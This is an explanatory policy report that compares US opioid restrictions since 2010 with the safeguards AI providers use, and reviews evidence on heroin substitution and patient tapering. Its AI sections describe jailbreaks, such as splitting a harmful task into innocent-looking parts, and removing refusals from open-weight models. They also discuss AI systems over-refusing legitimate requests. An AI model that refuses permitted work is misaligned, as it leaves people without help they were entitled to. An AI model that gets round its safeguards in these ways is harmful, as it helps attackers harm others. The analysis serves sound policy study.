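# When restricting dual-use capabilities backfires: opioid prescribing limits and access to AI

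## What is being restricted, and how can a restriction cause harm?

A dual-use capability is an ability or product that has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a strong painkiller relieves pain after surgery but can also cause addiction or death. Skill at finding software flaws is also dual-use, because an engineer must find a flaw to repair it and a thief must find it to exploit it. Governments and companies often restrict such capabilities by limiting who can get them, in what form, in what quantity, or for what purpose. The United States restricted prescription opioids from 2010 onward. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now restrict systems that can write software, explain biology or probe a computer network.

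A restriction can fail in two ways, through undertreatment and through substitution. Undertreatment is legitimate need that a restriction leaves unmet. For example, a doctor nervous about new rules might cut off a painkiller that was working for a patient with a damaged spine. In AI, undertreatment is useful work that a system refuses, delays or does worse. Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks a chatbot whether attackers could use a newly announced flaw against the hospital's servers, and the chatbot declines to discuss it. The servers may stay open to attack for another week.

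Substitution means switching to another product or source because a restriction has closed off the first one. Someone who used to crush and snort OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, may buy heroin once the pills no longer crush easily. The hospital's engineer may download a different AI model, remove its refusals and run it on a private machine. The switching share is the fraction of people losing access to the restricted product who move to a substitute. If a patient switches from oxycodone to ibuprofen and copes well, the people who wrote the rule would count that as a success. Substitution causes harm when the substitute is more dangerous than the product it replaces.

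### Opioids and the people who take them

Opioids are chemicals that reduce pain by acting on receptors in nerve cells. They include heroin, illegally made fentanyl, and prescription medicines such as oxycodone, hydrocodone, codeine and morphine, according to *Commonly Used Terms*, a glossary from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Opioids also produce euphoria, which is one reason people misuse them.

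Medical use means taking the drug as a doctor directs. Misuse is any other use, including taking somebody else's pills or taking one's own in larger amounts, more often or for longer than instructed. A patient who doubles the dose on a bad night has therefore misused the drug. Addiction, which the CDC prefers to call opioid use disorder, is a narrower category. It is a pattern of use that causes significant impairment or distress, with signs such as failed attempts to cut down or neglect of work and family.

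Tolerance and dependence are also distinct, and an ordinary patient can develop either. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect than it used to. Dependence means that the body has adjusted to regular use, so stopping causes unpleasant physical symptoms. When doctors want to reduce a dependent patient's dose, they therefore often use a taper, a planned reduction over time.

These categories overlap in practice. The Department of Health and Human Services warns in *What Are Opioids?* that even taking opioids exactly as prescribed can lead to a use disorder. Much misuse also starts from pain. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) cites 2020 survey figures on people who had misused a prescription opioid in the past year. The main reason for their latest misuse was to relieve physical pain for 64.6%, and to feel good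 or get high for 11.3%, while 2.3% said they were hooked. A rule that targets misusers will therefore partly affect people who are trying to treat their own pain.

### Why street opioids are riskier than pharmacy pills

Prescription opioids can kill, but the patient and doctor know the drug and the dose because a pharmacy tablet contains what its label says. People who buy opioids on the street often can't be sure of either. Small errors in dose matter with fentanyl because it is up to 100 times as strong as morphine. About two milligrams can be lethal, depending on the user's tolerance.

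The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that traffickers press fentanyl into fake pills nearly identical to real oxycodone tablets, and that only laboratory testing can show what a pill contains. Roughly half of the fake pills the DEA analysed in 2024 contained at least two milligrams of fentanyl. Powder varied far more. Its purity averaged 11.36%, but individual samples ranged from 0.07% to 82%, so two bags of the same weight could differ more than a thousandfold in the fentanyl they contained.

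People could once partly avoid this problem by using heroin, which is much weaker than fentanyl. But users and testing laboratories have told the DEA that heroin without fentanyl is now hard to find. In 2024, fentanyl was the main drug in 73% of seized samples that contained both, up from 34% five years earlier. Moving from pills to heroin therefore carries a different risk today than it did in the early 2010s.

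The danger from illicit drugs keeps changing and sometimes falls. According to a DEA leaflet (2026), 29% of tested fentanyl pills contain a potentially lethal dose, down from 76% in fiscal year 2023. Tanz, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* that overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024. But they also found that powder was replacing the generally weaker pills in the western states. Fentanyl levels in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59.3% up to the third quarter of 2024, then rose over the next two years to about 50% above their level at the start of 2023. In May 2026, the DEA issued an alert about producers mixing fentanyl with other synthetic opioids and sedatives, as reported in Washington Examiner's *DEA warns fentanyl in US has become ‘more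 unpredictable and lethal’* (2026). Any estimate of the harm from substitution therefore has to be tied to a particular year, and preferably a particular region.

### The main US restrictions since 2010

Opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids also rose about fourfold. Several bodies then introduced restrictions that worked in different ways.

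- April 2010: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, approved a new version of OxyContin. It was an abuse-deterrent reformulation, a change to a pill that makes it hard to crush or dissolve.
- July 2012: the FDA approved a safety programme for all long-acting opioids. Manufacturers had to change their labels and offer training to prescribers, who were free to skip it.
- August 2014: the DEA (2014) moved hydrocodone combination products, which pair the opioid with another medicine, from Schedule III of the controlled drugs law to the stricter Schedule II. Schedule II brings tighter rules on storage, record keeping and prescribing, including limits on refills. The change took effect on 6 October 2014, as a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *DEA Final Rule Reschedules Hydrocodone Combination Products* (2014), records.
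- March 2016: Dowell, Haegerich and Chou (2016), in *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain*, gave primary care clinicians voluntary advice on chronic pain outside cancer, palliative and end-of-life care.
- After March 2016: about half of the states passed laws that cap a first opioid prescription for acute pain at seven days or less. Many insurers and pharmacies adopted similar limits.
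- 2022: the CDC replaced the 2016 guideline and warned against using its recommendations as inflexible standards.
- July to December 2025: the FDA required new warnings on opioid labels about the risks of long-term use.

Each state runs its own prescription monitoring programme, a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Some states require doctors to check it before they prescribe. A check can reveal that a patient already has overlapping prescriptions or a dangerous combination of drugs.

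The CDC's 2016 guideline offered advice and left the decision with the clinician, but state legislatures and insurers then set fixed limits. The restriction that reaches a patient can be much harsher than the CDC intended.

### How a provider restricts an AI model

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn a user's request into a response. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor use and withdraw access. Its safeguards against misuse are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules.

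The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes these layers. A filter can screen a request before it reaches the model. Developers also train the model using human ratings of its responses, partly so that it declines certain requests. Another filter can check the response before it reaches the user. The provider can also log conversations, look for signs of malicious use and close an account.

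Each layer is imperfect. Filters use computing power, and some attacks get past them. Account closures can shut out safety researchers. Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. One method is to split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a would-be car thief asks in one conversation how to reach an ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch.

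Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses a legitimate request that its provider's policy would allow. As with the rigid limits that followed the CDC's advice, the rule as applied is stricter than the rule as written. A provider can try to reduce over-refusal through vetted access, in which it checks a user's identity or purpose and then relaxes some restrictions for that user, generally while continuing to monitor them.

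### Why an open-weight model is outside its developer's control

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. When users run a copy on their own machines, the developer cannot filter or log their conversations, or cut off their access by closing an account. The copy keeps the refusals the developer trained into it, but users can train them out. People call an open-weight model "uncensored" when someone has altered it so that it no longer refuses.

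Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. The provider of a hosted model can fix a fault for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people adopt it. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved. The developer's best chance to act is before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

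An open-weight model is not equivalent to a street drug, and Bengio and colleagues list good reasons to choose one. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, a small research group can study or adapt a model it could never afford to train, and speakers of a minority language can tune one to their needs. In February 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a user who switches from a closed model loses some capability, though perhaps not much.

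### Judging intent from a request

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an opioid has to judge the patient's purpose largely from what the patient says, because no blood test measures pain. A patient in agony and a patient who plans to sell the pills can both report severe pain that milder drugs haven't relieved. Some pills will reach dealers if the doctor believes everyone, but demanding more proof will send some people in pain home without relief and may still not stop the best liars.

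AI providers have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a request for the key weaknesses of national strategies for responding to biological threats. A health official might send it to fix those weaknesses, and an attacker might send the same words to exploit them. Making the model more cautious blocks more officials as well as more attackers. To tell them apart, the provider needs information that the request doesn't contain.

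Doctors have more of that information. They can examine the patient, read the medical history, order a scan and book another appointment, and a prescription monitoring programme can show them what other doctors have prescribed. The AI provider may have only a few lines of text and an email address. Account monitoring can link requests that look innocent one at a time, much as the prescription programme can link modest prescriptions from different clinics, but it fails when the user spreads the requests across several accounts or companies.

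Doctors and AI providers are similar enough that it is reasonable to ask whether restrictions on AI backfire in the same ways as restrictions on opioids. This hypothesis needs evidence that refusals block a meaningful amount of legitimate work, that users who are refused switch to other models, and that those models are more dangerous in use.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison between opioids and AI. Dependence pushes an opioid patient towards a substitute, while someone whose chatbot refuses can give up, rephrase the question or do the work by hand. The harm also falls mostly on the user in the case of street fentanyl, but mostly on others when someone misuses an AI model. So switching to a substitute, which would be a plain failure in drug policy, could be a partial success in AI. If a would-be attacker leaves a strong hosted model for a weaker open-weight one, the public may still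 be safer than with no restriction.

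## Did people who lost easy access to OxyContin turn to heroin and fentanyl?

Many people who lost easy access to OxyContin turned to heroin, and the evidence for this is among the strongest in drug policy research. There is also evidence, though weaker, that the change to OxyContin later caused a large share of fentanyl deaths.

### One change, felt unevenly

Purdue Pharma, the only maker of OxyContin, stopped shipping the original pill on 5 August 2010 and four days later began shipping only the abuse-deterrent version. The company gave no public notice and the price stayed the same, according to Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. The old pill held enough oxycodone for twelve hours, and anyone who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. The new one turned gummy when someone tried to crush it. People could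 still swallow too many, and some users got around the coating with ovens, freezers and solvents, but these methods took time and effort.

The pills still relieved pain for patients who swallowed them whole, so the restriction mostly affected people who misused the drug. That makes it a cleaner test of substitution than a policy that also led doctors to taper ordinary patients' doses.

National figures suggest that people switched from OxyContin to heroin, but they don't prove it. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people after barely changing in the previous decade. But during this period Florida was also closing clinics that sold opioids freely, states were setting up prescription monitoring programmes, and the country was coming out of a deep recession. Any of these might have pushed people towards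 heroin. Because the old pill disappeared from every state at once, researchers had no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing states. The old pill disappeared nationwide, but misuse of it had been much more common in some states than in others. If the reformulation drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Economists call an event like the reformulation a natural experiment because it affects some people more than others without any researcher arranging it.

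### Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common

Alpert and colleagues measured exposure with a large national household survey. Respondents saw pictures of pain pills and reported which ones they had used in the past year without a prescription, or "only for the experience or feeling they caused". The average share of people aged 12 and over who reported using OxyContin this way from 2004 to 2009 ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

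They then estimated an equation of this form for each state and year:

heroin deaths per 100,000 = state effect + year effect + d × earlier OxyContin misuse + error

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, such as a long-established heroin trade in one of them, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as a fall in heroin prices. The coefficient d, which has a separate value for each year, measures how many more heroin deaths a state had, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse. If the reformulation increased heroin deaths, d should be near zero before 2010 and rise afterwards.

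Before OxyContin's reformulation, heroin death rates followed the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states and were close in level, at 0.84 and 0.79 per 100,000. The rates diverged in 2011, and the gap widened in 2012 and 2013.

The restriction also reduced OxyContin misuse, as Purdue intended. Misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been highest and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest. For each additional percentage point of misuse before the restriction, a state's rate fell by about 0.8 points more.

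Alpert and colleagues estimated the effect on heroin deaths by fitting straight-line trends before and after the reformulation, controlling for demographics, unemployment and state drug laws. Each additional percentage point of misuse before the reformulation was associated with 2.5 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. A full point is a large difference between states. The gap in misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island corresponds to roughly 2.2 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with a national average of 1.06 before the reformulation. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 0.4 to 4.6 deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point.

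The check that best supports the causal claim separates OxyContin misuse from misuse of pain pills in general. States with high rates of one tended to have high rates of the other, so Alpert and colleagues put both measures into the same equation. The OxyContin estimate rose to 3.6, while general pain-pill misuse predicted slightly fewer heroin deaths. A broad crackdown on opioids, or a broad worsening of people's lives, should have raised heroin deaths wherever pills of any kind were popular. Instead, deaths rose more in states with more misuse of OxyContin, the one brand that had changed.

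The paper's most quoted estimate is that the reformulation explains "as much as 80%" of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Heroin deaths rose by 101% over those years. Alpert and colleagues calculated that they would have risen by only 21% in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin before the reformulation. No such state existed, so the calculation extrapolates beyond the data, as they acknowledge. The evidence that the reformulation increased heroin deaths is much stronger than the evidence for the 80% figure.

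### Was heroin spreading anyway?

Heroin use had started to rise before 2010. In a 2016 review, Wilson Compton, Christopher Jones and Grant Baldwin argued that the reformulation and similar policies were therefore not the main cause of the heroin epidemic. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slowly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain why deaths began to rise sharply in 2010, or why the change was sharpest in states with more OxyContin misuse.

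To find when the turn to heroin began, Evans and colleagues tested every date from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011. For each date, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then chose the date with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from their upward trend in August 2010, and heroin deaths broke from their earlier trend in September. Medical visits for heroin poisoning and recreational use of pain medicine also changed course around then, but these data were noisier and the changes were not clear enough to rule out chance. The researchers also ran the test on seven other opioids that the DEA tracks. None showed a statistically significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010, which counts against the idea that doctors had suddenly become stricter about opioids in general.

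The heroin trade was changing too. Adjusted for inflation, a gram of pure heroin cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012. Mexican suppliers had built networks that took orders by phone and sent drivers to suburbs and small towns. These changes must have made switching easier, but their timing makes them doubtful as a full explanation for the jump in deaths. The price fell only slightly between 2010 and 2012. Evans and colleagues calculate that each 1% cut in price would have had to raise demand by more than 15% to account for the jump. Alpert and colleagues found no link between a state's earlier OxyContin misuse and later changes in its heroin price.

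Price data can't entirely settle the question, because dealers might have chosen towns with many pill users and made heroin far easier to get there without making it cheaper. But a great many dealers would have had to do this at once, in the month after Purdue reformulated OxyContin.

It makes more sense to think heroin supply magnified the effect. Evans and colleagues grouped states by how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they already had, using the deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both were high. In those states, the new trend was steep enough to double the earlier death rate in about eighteen months.

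Florida's crackdown is a more serious competing explanation. In 2009 the state received a quarter of all the oxycodone shipped in the country, and people drove there from as far away as Ohio to buy it from clinics known as pill mills. Between 2009 and 2011 state and federal authorities shut down many of these clinics. When Alpert and colleagues left Florida out of their analysis, the heroin estimate barely changed. It fell a little, to 2.2, when they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia, where many Florida pills ended up. Using only western states, which had little to do with the Florida trade, they got 2.7, but this figure is much less certain because it is based on a quarter of the data.

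Evans and colleagues did find some evidence of a Florida effect. In states whose residents had used the pill mills, the most likely date for the break in heroin deaths was October 2011, when the last parts of Florida's law took effect. Heroin deaths in those states grew by a factor of 4.5 between August 2010 and the end of 2014, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. They estimated that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the rise in the affected states. This reduces the share of the rise attributable to the new OxyContin pill, but it doesn't weaken the case for substitution, because closing the pill mills also restricted supply.

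### The detour through Opana ER

Some people first moved to another prescription drug, Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone sold by Endo. Like the old OxyContin, it contained a large dose in a pill that was easy to crush. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) traced both drugs through DEA shipment records that identify each product by brand.

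Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the eighteen months after the OxyContin change. By January 2012, that growth had offset about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use, after adjusting for the drugs' strength. Opana ER replaced the lost OxyContin almost one for one in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but replaced about 3% of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii. Graham and colleagues found no similar growth in hydrocodone, codeine or other forms of oxycodone.

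Shipment records don't show who took the pills or how, so some of this growth may have been ordinary medical prescribing. But the main practical difference between the two drugs at that point was that people could still crush one of them.

In February 2012, Endo released a crush-resistant version of Opana ER, and supplies of the original fell by 99% by April. Heroin deaths then began to rise faster in states where Opana ER use had been high than in states where it had not, even when Graham and colleagues compared states with the same earlier use of OxyContin. So some of the heroin deaths that earlier researchers had attributed to OxyContin alone may have resulted partly from the reformulation of Opana ER. People could still dissolve and inject the new Opana ER pill, and public health researchers have linked that injecting to a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana.

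Heroin deaths grew by 343% between 2009 and 2016. Graham and colleagues estimate that they would have grown by 231% if Opana ER use had stayed at its level before August 2010. This estimate deserves as much caution as the 80% figure, and perhaps more, because states did not take up Opana ER at random. According to lawsuits against Endo, the company aimed its sales visits at doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin, so heavy use of Opana ER may partly reflect an opioid problem that was already severe.

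*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (2024) concludes that West Virginia's shift from prescription to illicit opioid deaths may have had more to do with falling shipments of prescription opioids than with the new OxyContin. West Virginia was one of the states where Opana ER filled nearly all of the gap, which helps explain this finding. The state had also received a lot of hydrocodone relative to OxyContin, and it had links to the Florida pill mills. We would therefore expect a later and more gradual shift to illicit drugs there. The OxyContin change was a strong shock nationally, but it was not the decisive one in every state.

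Graham and colleagues also point out that misuse of OxyContin was still growing in most of the country when Purdue changed the pill. All these comparisons of high-misuse with low-misuse states can therefore show what might have happened if Purdue had acted earlier, when fewer people were misusing OxyContin, or later, when more were, but not what would have happened if it had never changed the pill.

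### Did fewer people die in total?

If everyone who switched to heroin had otherwise been just as likely to die from pills, the reformulation would have changed little except the cause of death. Evans and colleagues say something close to this in their summary: "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death".

Their evidence supports a more modest claim. They found no statistically significant break in the national trend for heroin and opioid deaths combined, which is compatible with an exact one-for-one exchange, but also with a moderate fall or rise. When they split the states into four groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation in three of them. In the fourth, which had high oxycodone use and an established heroin problem, combined deaths rose slightly faster than before. States with just as much oxycodone use but little heroin did significantly better.

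Alpert and colleagues likewise found no clear change in total overdose deaths up to 2013. Their estimate is so imprecise that a fairly typical difference in exposure between states could have meant anything from 1 fewer death per 100,000 people to 1.5 more, compared with an average of about 13. Nobody can say with confidence, then, whether the reformulation raised or lowered overdose deaths in its first three years. The effect probably depended on how easy it was to find heroin.

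Probably only a small share of people who misused OxyContin switched to heroin, which makes the number of heroin deaths surprising at first. The psychiatric researchers Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis (2015) asked people in drug treatment how they had responded to the new pill. About a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, so roughly 23% of the whole group had switched to heroin. People in treatment have more severe addictions than most, so the share among everyone who misused OxyContin was very likely lower. Evans and colleagues note that only a small minority of people who misuse pain medicine move to heroin in any given period.

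Even if only a small share of people switch from pills to heroin, they can suffer great harm because heroin is much more lethal. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who use pain medicine recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. Someone who switches therefore more than triples their risk of dying, which can cancel out the benefit of two others stopping.

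The reformulation might bring better results later on, because pills that are hard to crush could stop new people from becoming addicted. Evans and colleagues roughly estimated this long-run benefit at 120 fewer deaths a year nationwide, but warned that it could take a decade or more to reach that level.

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA when their paper came out, did not dispute that people switch. He told Axios (*Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses*) that the cheapest substitute for someone with an addiction is often a street drug, and that abuse-deterrent pills "are not a silver bullet solution". *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025), a Canadian assessment, describes the evidence as mixed. Reformulated pills reduced snorting and injecting, but most Canadian opioid deaths had not involved tampering with pills, so requiring tamper-resistant ones could prevent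 only a limited number of deaths.

### Fentanyl, cocaine and the longer run

Fentanyl began to spread through the illicit supply in 2013, just as the first studies' data ended. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the state comparison to 2017, using the same survey measure of exposure and again separating OxyContin misuse from pain pill misuse in general.

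They estimate much worse outcomes. The table shows their 2017 estimates for a state where earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation (0.23 percentage points) higher.

| Type of overdose death | Extra deaths per 100,000 in 2017 | When the gap between states opened |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl | 4.5 | 2013, then very fast |
| Cocaine | 1.3 | Several years after the reformulation |
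| All drugs | 4.7 | Slowly at first, much faster after 2013 |

The first two rows overlap because many people who died had taken both drugs. When Powell and Pacula removed cocaine deaths that also involved synthetic opioids, the cocaine effect almost disappeared. Cocaine users in exposed states were dying because their cocaine was contaminated with fentanyl or because they were taking the two together.

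Powell and Pacula think the reformulation enlarged the illicit market because people who could no longer crush OxyContin bought heroin. Suppliers then stretched their product with cheap fentanyl to meet demand. Fentanyl also got into other drugs and killed people who may never have used OxyContin. If they are right, the restriction not only pushed people to a substitute but also made that substitute more dangerous, for existing users as well as new ones.

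They also looked for the long-run benefit that supporters had hoped for, which was that fewer people would become addicted. In that case, first-time treatment admissions should have fallen in the exposed states. They rose instead, both for heroin and for opioids as a whole. Treatment records are an imperfect guide, since states report them differently and people may be addicted for years before seeking help. Still, there was no sign of the benefit by 2017.

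The link between OxyContin misuse and later fentanyl deaths may partly reflect geography. Fentanyl spread first in the east, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that is easy to mix with fentanyl, and later in the west, where most heroin was sticky black tar. Rhode Island, Kentucky and West Virginia, which all had high OxyContin misuse, are in the east. If fentanyl arrived early in such states because of the local form of heroin, they would have had more fentanyl deaths by 2017 even without the new OxyContin pill.

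Powell and Pacula partly answer this objection. High-misuse states were not all in the same region, and a state's rate was, if anything, slightly lower when its neighbours' rates were high, which is hard to reconcile with a purely regional explanation. The results also held when they added controls for population, age, race and the share of residents born abroad, and when they used OxyContin shipments instead of the survey. But their published checks don't include a control that lets each region follow its own path from year to year, which would compare Rhode Island with other New England states rather than with Oregon. Without that control, fentanyl's uneven arrival remains the best alternative explanation for a good part of the effect after 2013. It doesn't undermine the finding on heroin, because the heroin gap opened two years before fentanyl began to spread.

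A middle position may well be the most plausible. Perhaps fentanyl would have come to these states anyway, for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, but the reformulation could still have raised the number of deaths by moving more people into the illicit market before fentanyl arrived.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, which would mean that it had more than doubled the national overdose rate by 2017. As in the earlier work, this estimate compares the real country with a hypothetical one in which nobody had misused OxyContin, and where overdose deaths fall gradually after 2010. Powell and Pacula suggest that better policy and more careful prescribing could explain this fall, but they also say it may simply result from extrapolating too far. The estimate is therefore a weak basis for arguing that the reformulation caused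 half of all overdose deaths in 2017.

### Hydrocodone and the darknet

The studies so far all concern changes to a pill's physical design. The DEA's stricter prescribing rules for hydrocodone products, which took effect in October 2014, were a different kind of restriction and offer a separate test.

Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, looked for effects of the rule change on the darknet, the part of the internet where people can trade anonymously. They used software to repeatedly copy listings from 31 of the largest illicit drug markets there, from October 2013 to July 2016. They then compared the trend in sales before the rule change with the trend afterwards.

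Prescription opioids made up a growing share of sales on American darknet markets after the change, and the increase lasted. Sales of other kinds of drugs did not rise in the same way, and neither did opioid sales in other countries, so it is unlikely that darknet markets were just becoming more popular in general. Buyers later moved towards stronger products, particularly oxycodone and fentanyl, so they were not merely looking for a new source of the drug that had become harder to get.

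The study is weaker evidence than the state comparisons because it covers only one rule change, and something else may have happened in the United States at about the same time. Martin and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes. Because the markets are anonymous, nobody can tell whether the new buyers were patients who had lost a prescription, people who used to buy diverted pills from a friend, or dealers stocking up. David Décary-Hétu, one of the researchers, argued in the University of Manchester's *US painkiller restrictions linked to increase in illegal online drug sales* that the sellers were meeting existing demand rather than creating it. If he is right, the rule change led some people who still wanted opioids to buy them from sellers whom no doctor or pharmacist oversees.

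## What happened to pain patients when doctors cut back on opioids?

Many pain patients lost some or all of their opioids after the CDC published its 2016 guideline. In most of the large American studies, patients whose doses were reduced went on to have more overdoses and mental health crises than patients whose doses stayed the same. It is less clear how much of this harm the reductions caused, because doctors often cut the doses of patients who are already struggling. The researchers who accounted for this most carefully found a much smaller effect than earlier researchers had, and only in patients on high doses.

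### How advice turned into fixed limits

The CDC's 2016 guideline measured doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which let doctors compare opioids of different strengths. One milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 MME, so a patient who takes 10 milligrams twice a day is on 30 MME. The CDC questioned daily doses above 50 MME and advised doctors to avoid 90 MME or more, according to *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* (2019). The CDC recommended tapering when the risks of a dose outweighed the benefits, by about 10% a week, or possibly more slowly for long-term users.

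Legislators and insurers could easily copy these numbers into rules. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, write that some states and health systems imposed strict dose limits with few exceptions, regardless of the patient's risk. Dose limits were harder than the seven-day caps for people who had taken opioids for years, because a patient on 150 MME could comply only by reducing their dose.

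The evidence on dose did not justify a fixed cut-off. In the 2022 revision, Dowell and colleagues cite observational studies in which chronic pain patients on 50 to 99 MME had 1.9 to 4.6 times the overdose risk of patients on less than 20 MME. But the researchers who ran those studies chose the dose ranges for their own analysis. Overdose risk rises continuously with dose, and no dose is free of risk.

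By 2019 the FDA and the people who wrote the 2016 guideline were warning doctors about rapid tapers. Dowell and colleagues later reported that some doctors had tapered patients quickly or stopped their opioids abruptly without consulting them, and that some had dismissed patients. Some policies also applied the guideline's advice on pain treatment to medicines that treat opioid addiction. They conclude that such practices contributed to untreated pain, serious withdrawal symptoms, overdose and suicidal behaviour. Two of the later paper's five authors, Dowell and Chou, had also written the guideline, so they had some reason to blame the way others had applied it rather than the guideline itself.

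The main remedy in the CDC's 2022 opioid guideline was to move most specific doses and durations from the headline recommendations to the supporting text. The guideline also separated advice on starting or raising a dose from advice on lowering one, which carries its own risks. A doctor may have good reason not to take a new patient to 90 MME but no good reason to force a lower dose on someone who has been stable at that level for ten years.

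The CDC received about 5,500 public comments on the draft. Some people complained that doctors needed more specific guidance, while others feared that any number would end up in a law. The CDC kept 50 MME in the supporting text as a point where doctors should pause and reassess before raising the dose further. The new guideline was still only advice, so it did not repeal state laws or bind insurers.

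### Patients whom the guideline did not cover

Someone with weeks to live has little reason to fear an addiction that might develop over years. The 2016 guideline excluded cancer and palliative care patients, but Dowell and colleagues report that some policies applied it to them anyway. The 2022 version also excludes pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain.

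Dowell and colleagues list people with cancer pain and people with sickle cell disease among the groups at risk of inadequate pain treatment, but they don't estimate how many lost opioids because of misapplied limits. The main tapering studies can't provide this estimate either, because most excluded patients with cancer.

Race also affected who went without opioids. Black patients were already receiving lower doses than white patients. In one study that Dowell and colleagues cite, doctors who saw evidence of misuse were substantially more likely to stop opioids if the patient was Black. This complicates the case for replacing fixed limits with clinical judgement, because doctors do not apply that judgement equally to Black and white patients.

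### Overdoses and crises after a taper

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients* (2021), by Alicia Agnoli and colleagues, compared periods after a taper with periods before or without one, using insurance records for 113,618 patients who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year. After a taper, patients had 1.68 times the rate of overdose events and 2.28 times the rate of mental health crises, such as a hospital visit for depression or a suicide attempt. The difference was about 3 to 4 events for every 100 patients followed for a year, according to Psychiatric News (2021). The risks were greater for patients who tapered faster or started from higher doses, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021).

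Agnoli and colleagues included any emergency visit or hospital admission for drug overdose, alcohol intoxication or drug withdrawal in their overdose figure. Tapering can directly cause withdrawal, so part of the increase may be people who felt terrible but had not taken a dangerous amount of anything.

Some doctors hoped that patients would do better on the lower dose after struggling during the taper. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) expected to find this in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, which followed 19,377 of the tapered patients for longer. They compared each patient's rate of events before the taper with the rate between one and two years after it began. They left out the first year so that the taper's immediate effects would not influence the result.

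The patients did worse. Overdose or withdrawal events rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients per year, and mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4. After statistical adjustment, the rates were 1.57 and 1.52 times as high as before the cutbacks. When Fenton and colleagues counted overdoses alone, the ratio fell to 1.40, which suggests that including withdrawal explains only part of the increase.

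In their results, patients who had stopped opioids completely by the end of the first year had about the same overdose rate as before the taper, while the rate nearly doubled among patients whose dose was back near its starting level. This doesn't fit a simple account in which less medicine means more harm. Unstable dosing may itself be dangerous, because patients lose tolerance on a lower dose and are then at greater risk when they return to the old one. But these patients' health or lives may also have been getting worse for other reasons, causing their tapers to fail.

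Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied deaths among nearly 1.4 million veterans who had an opioid prescription between October 2012 and September 2014. About 57% of them stopped opioid treatment, and 2,887 of the whole group (about 2 in every 1,000) died of overdose or suicide, according to ACP Internist's *Stopping opioid treatment linked to increased risk of death from overdose* (2020).

The risk of death was higher after patients stopped taking opioids, especially if they had taken them for a long time. *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment* compares the death rate after stopping with the rate among patients still in treatment. The hazard ratio was 1.67 for patients treated for up to 30 days, 2.80 for 31 to 90 days, 3.95 for 91 to 400 days, and 6.77 for more than 400 days.

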